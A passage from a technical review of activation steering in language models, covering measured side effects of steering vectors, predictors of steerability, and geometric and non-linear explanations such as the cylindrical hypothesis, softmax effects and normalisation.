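The low correlations come mostly from the probes. Replacing the prediction Wv_i with the real change in activation helped only in Gemma 3 12B, so W was not the main problem. Ong and colleagues then fitted new reading vectors directly to the measured side effects of every steering vector except a held-out one. On the held-out vector, the new reading vectors reached correlations of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.70, but fitting them requires measuring the side-effect matrix first.

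This result is the study's best evidence for a linear account of side effects. A linear function of the change in activation predicts a good part of them, but a different function best detects the behaviour in ordinary text. This is because a probe can use anything that accompanies the behaviour, even if the later layers don't respond to it and it therefore can't change the answer. Some of the improvement may come from learning the elaboration pattern.

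### Mathematical concepts

It is hard to say which side effects to expect when steering behaviours such as initiative and thoroughness, because their boundaries are fuzzy, whereas mathematical concepts have exact definitions and known relations. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using vectors for concepts such as "group" and "metric space". Each vector was the average activation on texts about the concept minus the average over all concepts.

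To measure an effect, Gangloff let the steered model write a text and then passed the text through the model again without steering. The readout for a concept was the projection of the average activation onto that concept's vector, which this report distinguishes from a probe reading. Because the second pass is unsteered, the readout reflects what the model wrote and not the vector added to the activations.

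In the main experiment, the model continued a text about one concept while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector of a more general parent concept, such as group for abelian group. Gangloff tested twelve such pairs and tracked the readouts of 136 concepts. Steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths. In the larger model, the parent's readout changed in the steered direction between about 15% and 55% of the typical activation length. In the smaller model, the range began at 24% for subtraction and 36% for addition. Weaker steering had no clear effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

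Even within this range, the effect was not very specific. On average, the parent moved more than its relatives and much more than unrelated concepts, but its median rank among the 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th. Some of this imprecision comes from the readout, since the parent ranked between 44th and 86th when Gangloff inserted real sentences about it into unsteered texts.

The effect on related concepts depended on how Gangloff built the vectors. Subtracting the average for general mathematical text, instead of the average over all concepts, left a large shared component, and the average cosine between two concepts was about 0.75. At 36% of the typical activation length, the readouts changed as follows, in standard deviations of the unsteered readouts:

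| Edit | 7B: parent | 7B: child | 32B: parent | 32B: child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add vector with shared component | +0.28 | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Add vector without it | +0.05 | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Subtract vector with shared component | −0.37 | −0.47 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Subtract vector without it | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.22 |

Removing the shared component nearly eliminated the side effect of addition on the child concept, as expected if contamination caused it, but in the smaller model it also removed most of the intended effect. Subtraction still lowered the child's readout by more than three quarters as much as it lowered the parent's. This need not be a fault, since a text about abelian groups that becomes less about groups should also become less about abelian groups.

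At very high strengths (1.3 times the typical activation length and above), subtracting the parent's vector raised the parent's readout, which it was meant to lower, by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The average readouts of its relatives rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations, and those of other concepts by 0.8 to 9.5. The parent's median rank was only between 62nd and 68th, so the rise had little to do with the parent in particular.

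A reversal cannot occur under the linear rule for addition, but that rule applies to the activation at the moment of steering. The readout comes from a second pass over the finished text, which was full of stray punctuation at these steering strengths. Projections that detect a concept in ordinary text can be meaningless on text this different.

### Capability and truthfulness

The slopes in the cross-effect matrix can miss a side effect if steering lowers a score equally whether its coefficient is positive or negative, because the best straight line through the scores is then flat. Benchmarks that compare the steered model with the unsteered one can still show the drop.

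*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including prompting and fine-tuning. It used up to 500 target concepts and 11 measures of side effects, among them fluency, general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH), social bias and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). It scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged the losses.

Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. One of the strongest methods, which learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token, raised the presence of the concept by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.11 to 0.12. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did also had a larger average loss. This comparison hardly changed when Yang and colleagues varied the weights of the 11 measures, unless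 they put nearly all the weight on a few. Directions computed without training on the model's outputs, such as the difference in means, generally had a worse trade-off than learned ones.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. In Gemma 2 2B, a few vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If f(s) is the accuracy at strength s, one can split its change into two parts:

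f(s) − f(0) = [f(s) − f(−s)]/2 + [f(s) + f(−s) − 2f(0)]/2.

The first part changes sign when the steering vector is reversed, as a linear side effect would. The second part is the same in both directions, as damage from pushing the activation too far would be. The experiment with reversed vectors suggests that weak steering has side effects of the first kind, and the incoherent text at high strengths suggests side effects of the second kind.

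A method can also reduce a model's capability by steering text that needs no steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its MMLU accuracy by 16 points. The projections of neutral tokens fell on the dishonest side of the method's boundary, so the method steered those tokens too. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when the target was compassion.

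Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, to test five steering methods for side effects, including effects on truthfulness and social behaviour. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 18 datasets, and measured side effects as the root-mean-square change in score over all datasets outside the steered category. Reasoning scores hardly changed, by less than 2 percentage points on average. Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring certain brands, and for moral and political judgments changed most, by an average of more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models.

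Siu and colleagues steered models against hallucination, to stop them from contradicting the text they were given. Gemma then agreed more often with left-leaning statements, and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it unpredictably changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

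Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition may be the cause. Random superposition could explain why the political shift has different signs in different models, but not why social behaviours were so sensitive in all of them while reasoning was not. That pattern looks more like Ong and colleagues' finding that some behaviours change easily whatever one steers.

Side effects also depended on the steering method, not only on the target concept. In Llama, two methods targeted unsupported claims, but steering with the first principal component reduced contradictions of the given text, while steering with a difference in means increased them. Contamination could explain the difference, but the methods also steered different tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vector.

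### Judged behaviour and latent coefficients

The entries of the cross-effect matrix resemble the interference terms b_j·a_i in one respect. Within the ranges of strength that Ong and colleagues used, the scores for judged behaviour changed almost linearly, as a latent coefficient would.

The text a model has already generated affects what it generates next, so steering can cause side effects even without interference or contamination at the steered layer. Suppose a vector raises only the latent coefficient for thoroughness. The answer gets longer, which leaves more room for examples, and the judge gives it a higher score for examples. That increase appears in the matrix as a side effect.

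Some behaviours are also incompatible by definition, such as terse answers and rich detail. Ong and colleagues checked whether such pairs could explain their results. Pairs that almost never scored high together in unsteered text made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs.

A coefficient can also change without any visible change in behaviour. In Gangloff's study, a judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to simple questions unrelated to the steered concept. Steering moved the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge called the two answers equally relevant to the concept in 95% to 98% of comparisons. When Gangloff instead inserted a single sentence about the concept that never named it, the readout moved by only 0.15 standard deviations, but the judge picked the edited answer as more about the concept 33 percentage points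 more often than the original.

One reason may be that these vectors are much better for detecting a concept than for making the model express it. Gangloff estimated which direction most increases the probability of a concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the cosine between this direction and the concept vector had a median of 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For emotions, it averaged 0.06 and 0.09, respectively. Across 48 mathematical concepts, steering with a concept's vector promoted its name more when the cosine was larger.

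The judges also make errors. In the study by Ong and colleagues, a second judge from another model family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first on the scores that both gave. Agreement with a person was much less consistent. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The correlations with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the threshold of 0.70 set in advance. An earlier check of the judge that Yang and colleagues used had found a correlation of 0.58 with human raters, about the same as the correlation of 0.57 among the raters themselves.

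Side effects defined in terms of a model's activations can be measured without a judge. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* defines collateral damage as unintended change in how an activation aligns with other feature directions. If S is the average of f fᵀ over those directions f, adding a vector δ changes the alignment by an expected squared amount of δ·(Sδ). The paper estimates S from the activations. For a fixed change in the projection onto v, the least damaging δ is proportional to S⁻¹v, which has the same form as the filter in linear discriminant analysis.

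The paper reports more precise control and less harm to unrelated tasks than standard methods. But its definition of side effects is based on projections, so it penalises changes that later layers might ignore. A vector that minimises these side effects can also be poor at steering towards the target concept, as the probes in AxBench were.

A more direct test would keep the text fixed. In one experiment, Gangloff passed the same texts through the model with and without the steering vector and compared the next-token probabilities, which removes the effect of the model processing its own steered output. Building a cross-effect matrix the same way, with readouts at the steered layer and several later ones, would show how much of each side effect is already in the activation and how much the later layers and the generated text add.

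## Why effects vary with the input and the steering strength

The side effects in the cross-effect matrix are averages over many prompts. A vector that works on average may do nothing or have the opposite effect on a single prompt. Tan and colleagues documented this in 2024 and found that reliability depended strongly on the target behaviour.

Braun measures the problem with two-choice questions, scoring each by the logit (the number that enters the softmax) of the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the logit of the other answer. An input is anti-steerable if steering towards the behaviour lowers this score. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. At a strength of 8, nearly all of them responded, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. For six of seven behaviours,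 the most accurate vector was one built for a different behaviour, and in one case its cosine with the behaviour's own vector was −0.42.

Under the linear rule for addition, adding αv changes each readout at the steered layer by the same amount on every input. The variation in steering's effects must therefore arise in the later layers or in the final step from scores to text.

### Predicting which vectors will work

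Braun's two predictors, agreement among the training differences and separation along the steering vector, came from a single model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar measures on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

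SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones),

where v is the difference in means. They compared it with the average cosine between v and the separate differences, which is Braun's agreement measure, and with two more complex geometric measures. They also ran an experiment on artificial activations with a known concept direction, to see which measures track how well v recovers that direction.

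| Measure | Correlation with steerability (range over six models) | Same, adjusted for dataset | Rank correlation with recovery of the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among differences | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.42 |

The first two measures are nearly the same. If the positive and negative texts were unrelated, the typical cosine between v and a single difference would be about √(SNR/(1 + SNR)), or 0.45 for an SNR of 0.25. Part of their correlation with steerability may also come from the length of v. If v keeps its original length, as in Braun's experiments, a longer v has a higher SNR and also moves the activation further at the same nominal strength.

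In the artificial data, each activation was the target direction times a coefficient, plus a random selection of other directions. The SNR hardly depended on how much the directions overlapped (−0.01) and only weakly on how many were active (−0.33). Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the SNR predicts steerability because it reflects how well v recovers the true direction. But only the target coefficient differed systematically between the two classes, so only sampling noise could make v deviate from the true direction. Real vectors are also contaminated by other concepts, which the SNR does not measure. For example, if polite texts are also one unit more formal, and the two directions are perpendicular, |v|² and the SNR both double, while the cosine between v and the politeness direction falls from 1 to 0.71.

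For sparse autoencoders, the arrangement of the dictionary gives some indication of how strongly a feature must be steered to have an effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest coefficient at which adding a feature's direction raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary, as measured by their average cosine with the 50 nearest directions, tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. They found no clear relationship at a later layer of the 2B model, or among the Qwen3 8B features that reached the threshold. Even in Gemma, crowding helped to rank features by the coefficient they needed but hardly predicted its value.

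Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a feature with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours, which add to the effect. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction. However, the model doesn't use the dictionary's other columns in its computation. If later layers compute refusal as a dot product with a vector r, adding αv changes the result by α r·v, however many neighbours v has. A simpler explanation is that refusal features cluster around r, so a feature in the middle of the cluster has both a large r·v and many neighbours.

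These measures predict which vectors will work on average, and none of them identifies the inputs on which a vector will fail.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute the variation across inputs to overlap between concept directions. They imagine a space in which each point determines the model's output. Let h be the point for the original output and h_c the point for a fluent output that expresses the target concept c. The difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts,

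q = h_c − h = Δ_1 a_1 + Δ_2 a_2 + … + Δ_m a_m,

where the directions a_i may overlap. The construction then has three steps.

1. The axis. The line along q is the ideal route from h to h_c. One can split each contribution Δ_i a_i into a part along q and a perpendicular part p_i. The parts along q add up to q, so the perpendicular parts cancel: p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m = 0.
2. The normal plane. The perpendicular parts may point in thousands of directions. Gao and colleagues keep two: the direction of p_c, which belongs to the target concept, and the main direction of variation among the others.
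3. The sectors. A real steering vector v has a part along the axis, a part in the plane and a remainder. They write the part in the plane as β_1 p_1 + … + β_m p_m, with each p_i projected onto the plane. If β_c exceeds the sum of the other coefficients, v lies in a high-sensitivity sector and the concept appears easily. Otherwise v lies in a low-sensitivity sector, which delays or suppresses the concept.

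The axis, plane and sectors differ from input to input, so one vector can fall into a favourable sector for one prompt and an unfavourable one for another. One theorem shows that the size of the part in the plane can be predicted from v and q, and a second shows that the sector cannot, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same q.

### How much follows from the definitions

The cancellation in the first step does not depend on overlap. If we remove from each vector in any set its component along the set's sum, the remainders add up to zero. For example, the perpendicular contributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to (1, 1), and their remainders are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

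The cancellation also makes the definition of the sectors ambiguous. Since the p_i add up to zero, adding the same number to every β leaves the vector unchanged. With a target and two other concepts, the coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) describe the same vector. The first set puts it in the high-sensitivity sector, because 1 is greater than 0 + 0, and the second puts it in the low-sensitivity sector, because 2 is not greater than 1 + 1.

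The proof of the second theorem uses a different definition, in which β_i is essentially the inner product of p_i with v's part in the plane. These β_i are unique but sum to zero, so the condition for high sensitivity reduces to β_c > 0. The favourable sector is then the half of the plane on the target's side, which q and the target direction a_c determine. The proof needs cases in which the other concepts together outweigh the target and cases in which they do not, but this cancellation makes the other concepts' total equal to the target's in size. The underlying lemma, that many lists of coefficients produce the same q when there are more concepts than dimensions, is correct. In compressed sensing, sparsity can remove this ambiguity.

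The first theorem is also weaker than it sounds. Its proof shows that the gradients of two lengths, that of v's whole perpendicular part and that of the portion that matters, never point in opposing directions, but this doesn't let us predict one length from the other. For example, if the perpendicular part changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 2) and only the first coordinate matters, the whole length rises from 1 to 2.06 while the length of the relevant portion falls from 1 to 0.5.

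Gao and colleagues present their hypothesis as a correction to the linear representation hypothesis, which they take to require perpendicular directions for independent concepts. They point out that three independent concepts cannot all have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. This is a fair objection to the causal inner product of Park and colleagues as an exact description of a model with more concepts than dimensions. But the equation h = Az + b does not require perpendicular directions, and adding a_i raises only z_i however much the directions overlap.

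Overlap alone cannot explain the variation either. How v divides between the axis and the plane depends on the input, but if later layers respond linearly to the activation, the two parts' effects always add up to r·v. The hypothesis predicts variation because it assumes a non-linear step, in which the sector determines whether the concept appears.

### The tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues looked for the cylinder in Gemma 2B by training vectors to make the model produce a given answer that expressed the concept. For each sample, they trained 20 vectors of increasing length. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane, then measured the loss at points around the cylinder. The three directions contained 95% of the variance, much of which is unsurprising because every vector started as a rescaled copy of the same difference.

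The loss had low and high regions that stayed at about the same angles along the axis. A linear function would also produce this pattern, because on any circle around the axis it is low on one side and high on the other, always at the same angles. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for a cylinder built from random directions. The trained directions therefore matter, but position along the axis mattered about twelve times as much as the angle.

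Three further tests used 100 concepts from AxBench, in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat:

- Shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to q made the concept appear only at higher strengths, but it also delayed the point at which the text broke down. This is a practical trade-off, but the shrunken vector is also shorter, and weaker steering would have both effects. Replacing the perpendicular part with a random one of equal length would have been a better control.
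- Steerability correlated with a product of powers of the sine and cosine of the angle between v and q, with a single peak as the total exponent varied. Gao and colleagues chose the best split of the exponent each time, and many smooth relationships would give a peak.
- Samples with similar q did not start to express the concept at similar strengths (the correlation was −0.03). In Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.02.

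The last result is the most useful because it shows that the overall change an input needs, as measured by q, is a poor predictor of how strongly one has to steer. Hidden sectors could explain this, but so could the model's initial tendency to express the concept or noise in finding the first successful answer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) concludes that aggregate trends are reliable but outcomes on single samples are not. The measurements support this conclusion whether or not the cylindrical hypothesis is correct.

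### Log-odds and S-shaped curves

A simpler source of variation is the conversion of scores to probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model's probability for a concept is a logistic function of a linear readout. Steering then shifts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to the strength, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The same vector can therefore have a large effect on one input and almost none on another. For example, a shift of 2 raises a probability of 2% to 13%, 50% to 88%, and 98.2% to 99.8%.

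They derive this by assuming that concept directions are nearly perpendicular, but overlap between the directions would change only the slope.

Examples in the prompt shift the log-odds too. With N examples of the behaviour, the full model is

log-odds = c + kα + γN^κ,

where c is the initial tendency, k measures the effect of steering, and κ is below 1 because later examples add less. Suppose c = −6, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 36 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, 16 examples are enough.

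Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the four constants for each persona and predicted Llama's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on average. The correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of examples at which the persona takes over was 0.97.

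But these results are averages over many questions, and the model fits averages better than individual answers. Averaging can also hide the size of the shift. If half the questions start at log-odds of −4 and half at 4, the average probability is 50%. Adding 2 to the log-odds of every question raises that average only to 56%, while a single question at 50% would rise to 88%. The linear relationship held only within a limited range of strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

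### When more steering promotes a token less

With more than two possible outputs, a linear change in scores can produce effects that reverse as the strength grows. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model whose output scores are a linear function of the activation. They assume perfect training, and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. For token y, let M(y) be its average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. Adding α times the difference in means then gives

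p_α(y) = p(y) exp(αM(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens).

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. Steering raises that average, so most of the tokens that gain probability at first eventually start to lose it. Suppose three tokens start at 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. Although each token's score changes in proportion to α throughout, the second token's probability peaks at 9.7% when α is about 2.6 and falls to 2% at α = 5, where the third token has 97%.

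The total probability of the target concept still rises along an S-shaped curve. Across eleven language models and twelve concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of individual tokens rose and then fell, while the concept's total probability followed a mostly S-shaped curve. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the concept faded from the text.

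The theory also predicts that a small push in either direction raises the average loss, because a model that has learned the true next-token probabilities already has the lowest loss possible. For small steering strengths α, the increase grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples it. On a million tokens of web text, the loss followed the predicted U shape near α = 0. At large strengths it levelled off because of normalisation, which the simplified model leaves out.

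### Normalisation: angle and length

Most current models divide the activation by its length, up to a constant and a learned scale for each coordinate, before each layer and the final matrix read it. A long steering vector makes the activation longer, so this division shrinks the coefficients of all the other concepts, even if their directions are perpendicular to the steering vector.

Take three perpendicular concepts and add 12 units of the third, first to a short activation and then to one four times as long:

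| Activation | Coefficients | Length | Coefficients after division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unsteered | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
| Short, steered | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | (0.23, 0.31, 0.92) |
| Long, unsteered | (12, 16, 0) | 20 | (0.60, 0.80, 0) |
| Long, steered | (12, 16, 12) | 23.3 | (0.51, 0.69, 0.51) |

The two unsteered activations have the same effect on the next layer. After steering, the first two concepts keep 38% of their strength in the short activation and 86% in the long one. The length of an input's activation therefore changes both the intended effect of steering and its side effects.

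Adding a perpendicular vector s times as long as the activation shrinks the other coefficients by a factor of √(1 + s²) after normalisation. At the upper limits on steering strength in Ong and colleagues' experiments, the other coefficients would shrink by less than 0.2% in Gemma 3 4B but by 4% to 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. As the strength grows without bound, only the direction of the steering vector v remains after normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then no longer depends on the prompt, which is why the loss levels off.

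*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxicity. Aparin and Gaintseva first trained probes on the activations, on the same activations scaled to length one, and on the lengths alone. Probes on the original and scaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on the lengths did little better than chance, so they conclude that the direction of an activation carries the concept. In most of the Llama and Qwen models, activation lengths vary little at the middle and later layers, so scaling could hardly have affected accuracy there. The result is more informative for Gemma 2 9B, where lengths vary much more.

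Aparin and Gaintseva steered each activation to a chosen cosine with the steering vector, either by rotating the activation, which kept its length, or by adding as much of the vector as necessary, which let the length grow. At high cosines, rotation damaged fluency and general knowledge much more than addition did, although both methods produced activations with the same direction. When they rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 and also lengthened them by 20%, perplexity was about 1.8 times lower than with rotation alone, and scores on the target tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

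They suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. A more specific explanation is that the next layer normalises its input, which removes the extra 20% of length, but adds its output to the unnormalised activation in the residual stream. Rotating a perpendicular activation to a cosine of 0.7 reduces its original content to 71% of its former length, so the outputs of later layers are larger relative to that content. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% brings the original content back to 86%, and plain addition leaves it at 100%.

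Activation length mattered less when Aparin and Gaintseva added the same amount of the vector to every token, since scaling each activation back to its original length afterwards made little difference. A fixed addition rotates short activations much further than long ones, and they conclude that the spread of angles across tokens also matters.

### What a linear model can absorb

A linear model of activations with a non-linear readout can therefore explain why effects differ in size between inputs, why they level off, why a token can first gain and then lose probability, and why strong steering weakens unrelated concepts. It is also consistent with inverted vectors, which detect a concept but steer against it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* requires such a vector to have a large effect that moves almost consistently downward as steering strength increases. A linear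 readout r with a negative r·v would produce this pattern.

Anti-steerable inputs are harder to explain. A logistic curve or softmax cannot produce them, because Braun's score is a difference between two logits. If those logits are linear in the activation, steering moves the score in the same direction on every input. Normalisation can make the direction depend on the input. For example, if the score is the first coordinate of the normalised activation, adding 3 × (1, 1) changes (0, 5) to (3, 8) and raises the score from 0 to 0.35, but changes (5, 0) to (8, 3) and lowers the score from 1 to 0.94. If this were the main cause, the model should already have a strong preference on most anti-steerable inputs, which researchers could check from the unsteered scores.

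If steering reverses its effect on inputs where the model has no strong preference, that would be evidence that concepts interact in the later layers. For instance, if a later layer multiplies two coefficients, raising the first increases the product when the second is positive and lowers it when the second is negative. The activation at the steered layer could still be an exact sum of concept directions, but no fixed readout vector would predict the effect of steering.

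*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes another departure from linearity. Along steering directions between languages, activations in a Llama model sit in three basins, one for each language. Refusal and compliance also have their own basins. If later layers pull activations back towards the nearest basin, a small push has little lasting effect, while a push into another language's basin changes the language. A fixed matrix between layers cannot reproduce this, because doubling the push would always double the change it passes on. The paper's steering method chooses the strength separately for each input so that the activation lands inside the target basin.
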